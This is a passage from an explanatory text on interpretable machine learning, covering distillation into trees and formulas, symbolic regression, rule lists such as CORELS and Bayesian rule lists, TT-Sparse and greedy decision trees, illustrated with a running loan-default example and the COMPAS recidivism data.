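and expands the leaf with the highest value. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and agrees with the network on 95 percent of them scores 0.02. One that receives 10 percent of inputs and agrees on 70 percent scores 0.03, so it goes first. The questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which packs more into each one.

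Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and compared them with trees from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
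| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, with an average of 10 questions on protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5.

The trees were less impressive as explanations of the networks. For the promoters dataset, the tree disagreed with the network on one test example in seven, and it matched the true answers slightly more often than it matched the network.

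A larger tree would probably agree more often, but a good one is hard to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that learning decision trees is computationally hard even for an algorithm that can query the model freely. The paper gives a faster, polynomial-time algorithm, but it needs access to the network's internal structure, so a customer who can only submit applications to a lender could not use it.

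### Soft labels and temperature

Ten years after TREPAN, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used the same procedure for a different purpose, to make models that could run on devices with little storage or computing power, such as hearing aids. They compressed large ensembles into small neural networks, usually with little loss of accuracy. Some of these networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters.

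The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who also wanted models that needed less computation. Their student for recognising handwritten digits had two layers of 800 units each, so it was no easier to read than the teacher. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide to the field, therefore distinguishes their method from distillation used for explanation. But Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's work on what the labels should contain also applies to readable students.

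A network that sorts inputs into classes first computes a score zᵢ for each class. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake for a carrot. Suppose the scores for these three classes are 5, 2 and 0:

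| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.947 | 0.522 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.047 | 0.286 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.006 | 0.192 |

An ordinary label only identifies the picture as a BMW, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate that it looks more like a truck than a carrot. At temperature 1, the probabilities for truck and carrot are so small that they have little effect on training. If a student swapped them, its loss would rise by only 0.08. At temperature 5, the same swap adds 0.94 after we multiply the loss by T². Hinton and colleagues use this factor because the training signal otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises. The student trains at the high temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. Hinton and colleagues also recommend adding a smaller loss term that rewards correct answers.

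Soft labels help even with only two classes. A lender using default records would need about 900 borrowers with late payments and low debt to estimate their 30 percent default rate to within 3 points. One query to the loan model gives exactly 30 percent, though that may not be the true rate. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that when a teacher is highly accurate and confident, its soft labels start to look like ordinary ones and distillation loses its purpose.

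In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, which closed 91 percent of the gap. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, after one adjustment to how readily it predicted a 3, because the soft labels on other digits indicated how much each resembled a 3. This is strong evidence that the labels carry information about how the teacher generalises. However, the adjustment was tuned on the test set, so the 98.6 percent is probably slightly too high.

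### Students that people can read

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used distillation to explain a neural network. Each internal node of a soft decision tree computes a weighted sum of all the features plus a constant, then uses the S-shaped function from logistic regression to turn it into the probability of taking the right branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, the gradient methods that train neural networks can also train the tree.

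Frosst and Hinton found that a soft tree distilled from a network generalised better than one trained directly on the data. It was still less accurate than the network, according to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019).

Soft trees are also harder to read than ordinary ones. A single soft question can reproduce the loan model almost exactly. The node computes 2.62L + 1.88D − 3.77, the left leaf holds a 7.9 percent risk of default, and the right leaf holds 100 percent. An applicant with both problems goes right with probability 0.67, so weighting the two leaves by their probabilities gives her a risk of 70 percent. But no group of applicants always defaults, and the number 2.62 is hard to interpret. An ordinary tree is easier to follow, though it needs three questions to do the same job.

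Additive models are better suited to auditing a score that a company keeps secret. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trains two readable models on the same features, one to imitate the secret score and the other to predict real outcomes. The auditor compares them feature by feature. If late payments add 35 points in the model that imitates a lender's score but only 20 in the model of actual defaults, the lender may be penalising late payments more than the defaults justify.

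This requires only a dataset with the scores and outcomes, so the auditor does not need to query the secret model. Tan and colleagues tried it on four public datasets, including one on Lending Club loans and one on COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

The comparison can go wrong if the secret score uses a feature the auditor does not have. If lenders also look at income, and people with low incomes more often pay late, the copy will attribute part of income's effect to late payments. Tan and colleagues therefore designed a statistical test for missing features. Using it, they found that the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica probably lacks at least one key feature that the score uses, so claims based on this dataset about how COMPAS weighs a particular feature call for caution.

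### Students that fall short

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distilled ordinary neural networks into readable networks of logic gates, with mixed results. A logic network turns each numerical feature into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an enzyme level exceeds 40, combines them two at a time with operators like AND and OR, and then counts the votes for each class. For one patient in a hepatitis dataset, they traced the diagnosis to thresholds on three blood measurements, and the vote was 8 for disease and 7 for health.

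They tried four ways of distilling on 20 datasets. The table gives some of the results, in accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Teacher | Logic network without distillation | Best of four distilled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| Letter recognition | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
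| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Each of the four ways of distilling beat the undistilled network on only 9 to 11 of the 20 datasets. The best of the four on each dataset beat it on 17, but picking the best after seeing the test results makes any method look better than it is. An analyst who picked one of the four in advance should not expect much benefit from it.

The large gaps on letters and pancreatic cancer suggest that the student's form limited its performance. Better labels cannot help a model represent a function that its form excludes, just as an additive copy of the loan model cannot represent the interaction. Logic networks are also hard to train because the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers, so training may account for some of the shortfall.

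The student was more accurate than its teacher on the heart disease and eye movement datasets, so the two must disagree on some cases. The higher accuracy is useful if the student will replace the teacher, but the disagreements make the student a less faithful explanation of the teacher.

If the student is nearly as accurate as the teacher, it is often simplest to use the student instead. The readable model then makes the decisions itself, so its fidelity to the teacher no longer matters.

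### Distilling a model into a formula

In symbolic regression, the student is a formula, and an algorithm searches for its shape as well as its constants. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, write the aim as minimizing

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λC(f)

where C(f) measures the complexity of the formula and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. When the purpose is distillation, yᵢ is the teacher's output. The usual way to measure complexity is to draw the formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends, and count the nodes. The formula 2.5 + 35L + 25D has nine nodes, four operators and five variables or constants.

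Ibata and colleagues calculate that a single 40-node tree shape from a benchmark of physics equations allows about 10³² different formulas. Because there are so many possibilities, most programs search by imitating evolution. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes one of these programs, PySR, which starts with several separate populations of formulas. PySR repeatedly draws a few formulas at random and picks a winner, usually the one with the best combination of accuracy and brevity. It then copies the winner with a small change, such as a new operator or an extra term, or swaps parts of it with another formula. Occasionally, it also simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations.

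PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length. For the loan model, 20 + 50LD has seven nodes and a mean squared error of 50. The additive copy is longer and has a mean squared error of 56.25, so the search would discard it. Eleven nodes are enough for an exact formula, 30(L + 1/3)(D + 2/3) + 10/3. But length is only a rough guide to readability. The original formula, 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD, has fifteen nodes, yet most people would find it easier to understand than the eleven-node version because each of its terms means something.

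To pick one formula from the list, PySR looks for the step that gives the largest proportional fall in error per extra node. An example from *SymTorch* comes from a network trained on particles that repel each other with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them:

| Complexity | Formula, leaving out some constants | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.0888 |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 |
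| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 |

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, and m₂ is the mass of one of them. Raising the complexity from 16 to 18 halves the error, and raising it to 20 barely changes it, so PySR picks the formula with complexity 18. This is the right law, because a force of size m₂/r² has a horizontal part m₂Δx/r³ and a vertical part m₂Δy/r³, and the formula is a mixture of the two.

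### Force laws from graph networks

The search succeeded partly because of how the teacher, a graph network with two components, was built. The first component takes a pair of particles and outputs a few numbers, called a message. The network adds up all the messages for a particle, and the second component turns the sum into a predicted acceleration. This matches the physics, in which the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from all the others. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer distilled only the first component. If each component has a million candidate formulas, searching for both at once means a trillion combinations, while searching for them separately means two million candidates. They report that symbolic regression applied directly to the raw data failed to find the forces.

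The search worked better when the network's messages were short. The experiments covered four kinds of force and sought a formula for two numbers in each message, making eight formulas in all. In networks whose messages had 100 numbers, the search found the right form for four of the eight. When the messages were gradually cut to two numbers during training, it found the right form for all eight, allowing for small errors such as an extra constant or a missing direction. Yet the two kinds of network predicted about equally well. For the electric-type force, the average error was 18.2 with long messages and 19.4 with short ones. An accurate network may therefore contain a simple law that is spread across too many numbers for the search to find.

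The network may also contain no such law. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer contrast their results with those of Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the motion of planets. The transformers predicted orbits accurately, but when Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the predictions, they got different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation. A network that had learned Newton's law should have implied the same law for every sample. The differing laws are therefore better evidence that the network had not learned it than a single failed search would be, since that search might only have been too short.

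The difference between the two cases probably comes from the restrictions on the teacher. Short messages nearly force a graph network to represent forces between pairs, while a transformer can predict orbits in many other ways. The researchers who recovered the force laws also knew what they were looking for and gave the search helpful variables, such as the distance r. The approach has produced at least one new result, a formula for the density of dark matter that beat hand-designed ones, in earlier work by Cranmer and colleagues (2020).

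Splitting the problem first can also make the search easier. Ibata and colleagues train a neural network on the data and use its derivatives to check whether the unknown function separates into parts. If f(x, y) is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, then the rate at which f changes with x does not depend on y, and the program can search for each part separately. (The loan model would fail this check, since the effect of late payments depends on debt.) With this method, they were the first to recover all 120 equations in a standard physics benchmark, though they did so using data without noise, and real measurements always contain some.

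A distilled formula can also predict better than its teacher. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer trained a network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a simple set of equations with chaotic behaviour, and replaced the core of the network with formulas. On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the replacement nearly doubled the error, though the error stayed small. On 200 new trajectories, the formulas did substantially better than the network, probably because the network had overfitted. Their predictions there differ from the network's, which makes the formulas useful as physics but a poor account of the network on those trajectories.

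### Formulas in place of transformer layers

*SymTorch* also applies symbolic distillation to language models. In one experiment, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer fitted formulas to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems. For the product of x₀ and x₁, PySR chose

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

This is close to the right answer, with a small error term. They present such formulas as the operations the model has learned, but the sine is there because the search was allowed to use sines and one happened to fit the pattern of mistakes, so it is not evidence that the model computes a sine. The formula summarises the model's outputs, which the model may produce in a completely different way.

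In another experiment, researchers tried to use symbolic regression to make a language model faster. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, a small neural network that processes the numbers for one word or word fragment at a time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, the block takes in 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression. The researchers first compressed these to 32 with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They compressed the block's output to eight numbers, then searched for a formula for each.

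They replaced the blocks in one layer, then two, and so on, starting with the layers where replacement did the least harm. To see where the damage came from, they also ran the model with the compression but the original blocks, and with the blocks removed. The table shows the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The unmodified model's perplexity was 10.8.

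| Layers changed | Gain in speed with formulas | Rise in perplexity, formulas | Rise, compression only | Rise, blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 18.7% | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |

Replacing one to seven blocks raised throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by 2 to 19 percent. Compression alone degraded the model at least as much as compression and formulas together, so most of the loss came from reducing 1,536 numbers to 32 and the output to eight, and almost none came from the formulas.

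But removing the blocks gave practically the same speed, and the formulas avoided only between a fifth and a third of the damage that removal caused. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer claim that no open model of similar size is both faster and better at predicting text than their modified versions. Their own figures support this only for up to four layers. With five layers replaced, the modified model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B, 14.2, and is 12 percent slower. With six or seven, it is worse on both counts. (Perplexities of models that divide text into different pieces are not strictly comparable, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.)

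These formulas do little to explain the language model because their inputs are mixtures of 1,536 internal numbers, and nobody knows what most of those mixtures represent. In Lipton's terms, the formulas lack decomposability. The force laws were readable because their inputs were masses and distances.

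## Rule lists and rule sets

Rule-based models predict by checking which conditions an input meets, rather than by arithmetic as regressions and formulas do. Each rule gives a set of conditions and the prediction to make when they hold, such as "if an applicant has late payments and high debt, predict a 70 percent risk of default". A model usually needs several rules and a way to choose between them when more than one applies.

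In a rule list, the rules have an order and the first one whose conditions hold gives the prediction. A default rule at the end covers everyone else. Four lines reproduce the loan model exactly:

1. If late payments and high debt, the risk is 70 percent.
2. Otherwise, if late payments, it is 30 percent.
3. Otherwise, if high debt, it is 20 percent.
4. Otherwise, it is 10 percent.

The rules in a rule set have no order. In the simplest kind, every rule predicts the same class, and the model predicts that class if any rule applies. A lender that refuses everyone with a risk above 15 percent could use the set "refuse if late payments" and "refuse if high debt". An applicant with both problems matches both rules, but this causes no conflict because both lead to refusal.

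### Order and overlap

Overlap becomes a problem when rules give different predictions. For example, a set might contain "refuse if late payments" and "approve if low debt". An applicant with late payments and low debt matches both, so the model needs a way to break the tie, such as using the rule that was right more often in training, and neither rule alone is a sufficient reason for the decision.

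Such conflicts are common. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) checked the rule sets that two tools, Orange and Boomer, learned from public datasets. In about 50 percent of Orange's pairs of rules with different predictions, and 99 percent of Boomer's, both rules could apply to the same input. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it adds up their votes as boosting does. The counts cover every logically possible input, so some of these conflicts may never arise in practice. Still, a reader can take a matching rule's conditions as a guarantee of the prediction only if no conflicting rule can also apply.

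The order of a rule list settles every conflict between its rules, but it also means that a later rule applies only when the earlier ones don't. In the list above, "If late payments, 30 percent" is correct only because line 1 has already covered applicants with both problems. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, give a realistic example, a list that predicts whether someone has a high income. Its second rule predicts a low income for anyone who is single, and its fourth predicts a high income for anyone with a master's degree or doctorate. The list therefore predicts a low income for a single person with a doctorate, even though the fourth rule, read alone, predicts a high one.

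When a rule late in a list makes the prediction, the full explanation includes why each earlier rule with a different prediction did not apply. A reader can work this out for a short list, but Siala and colleagues note that finding a minimal set of facts that guarantees a list's prediction is computationally hard in general.

A third option is to let every matching rule contribute. *RLIE* (2025) describes a model that treats each rule as a yes-or-no feature in a logistic regression. For the loan model, the score would be

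s = −2.20 + 1.35 × [L] + 0.81 × [D] + 0.88 × [L and D]

where each bracket is 1 if the rule applies. An applicant with both problems matches all three rules, and her score of 0.84 corresponds to a 70 percent risk. This handles overlap smoothly, but the reader has to do arithmetic again.

### Greedy learning

The older methods build rules greedily. RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, sets aside part of the training data for pruning. It grows a rule on the rest by adding the most informative condition at each step, then deletes conditions if the rule does better on the pruning data without them. It removes the examples that the finished rule covers and starts on the next rule. At the end, it tries to improve each rule.

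Greedy methods are fast, but they can miss conditions that only help in combination. Suppose again that the four kinds of borrower are equally common and default at the rates in the loan model. Predicting "no default" for everyone gives an error of 32.5 percent. Adding the rule "if late payments, predict default" leaves the error unchanged, and adding "if high debt, predict default" instead raises it to 37.5 percent. Adding only "if late payments and high debt, predict default" lowers it to 22.5 percent. A learner that judged one condition at a time by its error would never find that rule. RIPPER's information measure would still score late payments as useful here, since those borrowers default more often, but it can fail in the same way on other data.

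### Bayesian and falling rule lists

*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayesian rule lists, which search more widely. The method first collects conditions that occur often in the data. It then scores any list built from them by multiplying the list's prior probability by the probability of the observed outcomes given the list. The prior favours short rules and lists close to a length that the analyst chooses. The second probability is high when each rule picks out people who mostly had the same outcome.

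There are far too many possible lists to score them all, so the algorithm searches step by step, each time proposing to add, remove or move a rule. It accepts changes that raise the score and sometimes ones that lower it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a list that no single change can improve.

Each rule has a risk estimated from the people it captures. With a uniform prior, if 6 of the 8 patients captured by a rule had a stroke, the estimate is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 70 percent, slightly less extreme than the raw 75 percent.

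Letham and colleagues tested the method on about 12,600 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. From more than 4,000 features, it produced this list for the risk of a stroke within a year:

| First condition that holds | Stroke risk |
|---|---|
| Paralysis on one side, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
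| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The method's AUC was 0.756, compared with 0.721 for the expert-designed CHADS₂, but its rules came from the same database as the test patients, which gives it an advantage over a score designed elsewhere. The list is about as easy to use as CHADS₂.

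The last line of this list has a higher risk than the one above it, so a doctor cannot find the patients most at risk by working down from the top. In a falling rule list, which Wang and Rudin proposed in the same year, the risks must decrease from top to bottom. The four-line loan list already meets this requirement. In the stroke list, replacing "aged 70 or under" with "over 70" would put the last two lines in the right order.

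The restriction can also make a list longer. If secured loans are safe whatever the borrower's history, the first rule of an ordinary list can cover them. In a falling list, this low-risk group must come later, so every high-risk rule may need the extra condition "and the loan is unsecured".

Chen and Rudin (2018) developed a search for the best falling list. According to *Falling Trees* (2026), the search builds lists by sampling one condition after another, and it stops adding to a list when a calculation shows that no further rule could improve it. *Falling Trees* extends this search to look for the Rashomon set of near-best lists.

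### How CORELS finds the best list

A greedy or Bayesian method may produce an excellent rule list, but the analyst cannot tell how much better another list would have been. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presents CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that lets the analyst determine this for a fixed collection of candidate conditions.

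The algorithm starts by mining the candidates, which means listing the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that are common enough in the data. In the recidivism study below, 13 yes-or-no features gave about 122 candidates with one or two conditions each. CORELS then looks for the list with the lowest value of

score = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 percent of the examples to be worth including. Each rule predicts the majority outcome among the people it captures, so the search only has to choose the conditions and their order.

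The possible lists form a tree that starts from the empty list, with each branch adding one rule to the end. A partial list, or prefix, leads to every longer list that begins with the same rules. The tree is too large to search in full. For the recidivism data, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of up to ten rules, and Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking them all would take 21 million years.

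Like RiskSLIM, CORELS uses a lower bound to discard most of the candidates. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.30, and a prefix has two rules that misclassify 29 percent of all the examples. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the prefix scores 0.29 + 0.02 = 0.31. Later rules cannot correct its mistakes, because the first matching rule determines each prediction, and they can only add errors and penalties. No list that begins with this prefix can score below 0.31, so CORELS discards all such lists.

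CORELS can also look one step ahead. A two-rule prefix with errors of 0.275 has a bound of 0.295, which is below 0.30. But any longer list would add at least 0.01, raising the bound to at least 0.305, so it does not extend the prefix.

Three further checks make the search much faster:

- **Minimum support.** Every rule in an optimal list must capture at least a share λ of the examples. Deleting a rule saves λ and, at worst, misclassifies everyone it captured, so a rule that captures fewer people costs more than it can gain. It must also classify at least a share λ correctly. With λ = 0.005 and 6,217 training examples, that means at least 32 people.
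- **Reordered prefixes.** Two prefixes with the same conditions in a different order capture the same people and leave the same people for later rules. Any continuation works equally well after either, so CORELS keeps only the order with the lower bound. On data about police searches in New York, the search took more than 68 times as long without this check.
- **Identical examples.** If two people have the same features but different outcomes, every list is wrong about one of them. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the bound. Without this check, the recidivism search ran out of memory after more than 180 times the normal running time.

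The minimum-support argument does not apply to falling rule lists. Deleting a rule from such a list moves the people it covered to later rules, which can raise a later rule's risk above an earlier one's and break the required order.

When no unexplored prefix remains, the best list found is certified optimal. We can check this by hand on the loan data. Borrowers within each of the four groups look identical, so any model is wrong about at least 10, 30, 20 and 30 percent of them, or 22.5 percent on average. With λ = 0.01, any list that contains a rule therefore scores at least 0.235. The single rule "if late payments and high debt, predict default" scores exactly 0.235, and the empty list scores 0.325, so no list can beat the single rule.

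On the recidivism data, CORELS typically found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that it was the best. An analyst who stops the search early will therefore often have the optimal list, but without proof that it is optimal.

The certificate applies only to the training data, the mined candidates and the chosen λ. It does not guarantee that the list will do well on new people, or that no other set of features would have been better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that CORELS handles hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of features, because the number of candidates grows too quickly. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

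Some later methods don't mine all the candidate rules in advance. Yu and colleagues (2021) translate the problem into a logical formula and use a general-purpose solver to build the rules. The solver minimises the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules, because the number of conditions probably better reflects the effort of reading them. For unordered sets, column generation starts with a few rules, picks the best combination, searches for a new rule that would improve it, and repeats.

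### A three-rule list and COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the records that ProPublica published about people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. With λ = 0.005, the most common result was a list of three rules and a default:

1. If aged 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
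2. Otherwise, if aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

They split the 6,907 records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. In seven runs, CORELS produced this list, sometimes with its rules in another order. In the other three, it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 percent. Random forests and seven other methods did about as well, with no statistically significant differences. An even simpler list, using only age and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

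This is good evidence that a complex model gains little on these data, though part of the reason is that nothing predicts new charges well from them. About 46 percent of the people faced a new charge, so answering "no" every time would be right 54 percent of the time. To compare the methods, Angelino and colleagues had to turn COMPAS's ten-point score into a yes or no, counting medium and high scores as yes, so the test doesn't show whether COMPAS ranks people better within those two groups.

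The short list could replace COMPAS, but similar accuracy does not make it a faithful copy. Tan and colleagues warn that ProPublica's data probably lack a feature COMPAS uses, but this matters less here because comparing accuracy requires only the scores and the outcomes.

The list's predictions would be easier to dispute than those of COMPAS, which needs answers to more than 130 questions, some of them hard for officials to verify. But the list wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones, the same disparity that ProPublica had criticised in COMPAS. The list does not use race, but black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6). To control such gaps, Aïvodji and colleagues' version of CORELS accepts a list as the best so far only if the difference between groups, on a measure such as the false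 positive rate, stays within a set limit.

Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are predictive, not causal, and should not be used to make policy. Their score for a list also counts jailing someone who would not have reoffended the same as releasing someone who does, though few judges would consider these errors equal.

The warning also applies to their other experiment, which predicted whether a police search in New York would find a weapon. One rule list selected under a quarter of the searches, and these accounted for at least half of the known weapons. But the data cover only people officers had already chosen to search, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if officers chose differently.

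### Learning rules by gradient descent

Neural networks are trained through small weight changes, which do not work directly for rules because a condition is either in a rule or out of it. *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) avoids this problem by training a restricted network and then translating it into rules.

The network takes yes-or-no inputs. Each of its rule nodes selects a fixed number k of them, computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. For example, a node that computes L + D − 1.5 outputs 1 only if both features are 1, so it represents "late payments and high debt". A final layer computes a weighted sum of the node outputs and the original features, as in the logistic formula for the loan model above.

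The hard part is learning which inputs each node should use. The network gives every input a score sᵢ, and when it makes a prediction, the node uses only the k inputs with the highest scores. To update the scores, training acts as though each input were partly selected, with weight

πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression, τ is a temperature that controls how sharp the selection is, and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k. For four inputs and k = 2, the weights might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The third input has no influence on the current prediction, but its score can still rise enough for it to replace the second.

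After training, a program tries all 2ᵏ combinations of a node's k inputs, records each output in a truth table, and uses a standard algorithm to find a short equivalent formula. It ignores combinations that never occurred in the training data. This shortens the rules, for example from an average of 19 conditions to 7 for nodes with six inputs. But the rules may differ from the network on new combinations. If no borrower in the training data had both late payments and high debt, the program would fill in that row of the table with whichever output gave the shorter rule.

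Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with other rule-based methods on 28 datasets. TT-Sparse had the best average rank on the 14 two-class datasets and came first on all seven datasets with more than two classes. On the seven regression datasets, it came slightly behind RuleFit, an older method that takes its rules from a tree ensemble. All three authors are affiliated with a company that sells TT-Sparse, so independent tests would be useful.

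They also included TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data, as a black-box comparison. Some of the two-class results, in AUC, were:

| Dataset | TT-Sparse | Conditions in its rules | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| COMPAS | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Credit card default | 0.792 | 128 | 0.788 |
| Bank marketing | 0.910 | 112 | 0.935 |
| Road safety | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 |
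| Forest cover | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |

Rule sets with a handful of conditions matched the black box on heart disease and COMPAS, but sets with about 200 conditions were still far behind it on road safety and forest cover. Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people cannot understand rule sets with more than 50 conditions. By that standard, the models they report for 10 of the 14 two-class datasets are too long to understand, even though every rule is explicit.

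### Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

A short set of rules may handle the easy cases well and the others badly. A hybrid model uses rules where they work and sends everything else to a black box. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes one with positive and negative rules. The model predicts positive if an input matches any positive rule, and negative if it matches only negative rules. If no rule matches, the black box makes the prediction. These rules make decisions themselves, whereas an anchor is a rule that describes what a black box does near one input.

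In a hybrid model, the analyst can adjust how many cases the rules decide instead of the black box. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) uses a training objective that combines the error with a penalty for complex rules and a reward for the share of cases that the rules decide. A large enough reward produces a purely rule-based model, and a large enough penalty leaves only the black box. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses a rule list for the readable part. The advantage is that the same rules determine which cases the list handles and what it predicts for them.

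It matters to applicants which cases the rules decide. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk above 25 percent. The rule "if no late payments, approve" is always right under the loan model, and it decides half of the cases if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The black box decides the rest, including every refusal. The lender could accurately say that half of its decisions are transparent, even though no refused applicant would get a reason.

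### Numbers, totals and images

Most rule learners need yes-or-no conditions, so someone has to cut continuous inputs into ranges first. The cuts limit which rules the learner can find. ProPublica's data grouped everyone under 25 together, and Angelino and colleagues split that group into finer ranges before running CORELS. Without that change, the rule about men aged 18 to 20 could not have appeared. Cuts also create sudden jumps in the predictions. Under the three-rule list, the prediction for a man with no prior offences switches from yes to no on his 21st birthday, though his risk surely changes gradually. TT-Sparse also needs its inputs encoded in advance. NeuRules learns the cuts together with the rules, but it ranked well behind TT-Sparse in Soegeng and colleagues' tests.

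Rules are also a clumsy way to express totals. A scoring system can express "at least three of these five warning signs" in one line, with a point for each sign, but a rule set needs ten rules, one for each combination of three signs.

Images are harder still, because they do not come with readable features to use in rules. As with Shen's digit trees, a condition on a single pixel means nothing to a reader, and the pixel shows something different if the object moves slightly. Angelino and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers to recognise parts of an image and combining their outputs with CORELS. A reader could then follow the final rule, but would still not know why a classifier had detected a particular part.

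## Sparse decision trees and the cost of simplicity

A decision tree is a set of rules, one for each path from the first question to a leaf. Every input follows exactly one path, so the rules cannot conflict, and a reader can check a prediction without looking at the rest of the tree. However, it is hard to find a tree that is both small and accurate.

### How greedy trees go wrong

Most trees come from greedy algorithms such as CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. At each step, CART tries every question and keeps the one that leaves the purest groups. It usually measures this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that defaulted. This is the chance that two borrowers picked at random from the group had different outcomes. It is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if half the group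 defaulted.

When the four kinds of borrower in the loan data are equally common, the impurity of the whole group is 0.44. Splitting on late payments lowers the average impurity to 0.38, and splitting on debt lowers it to 0.41, so CART splits on late payments first. As with greedy rule learning, an algorithm that counted errors at each step would not split at all, because neither split reduces the number of errors.

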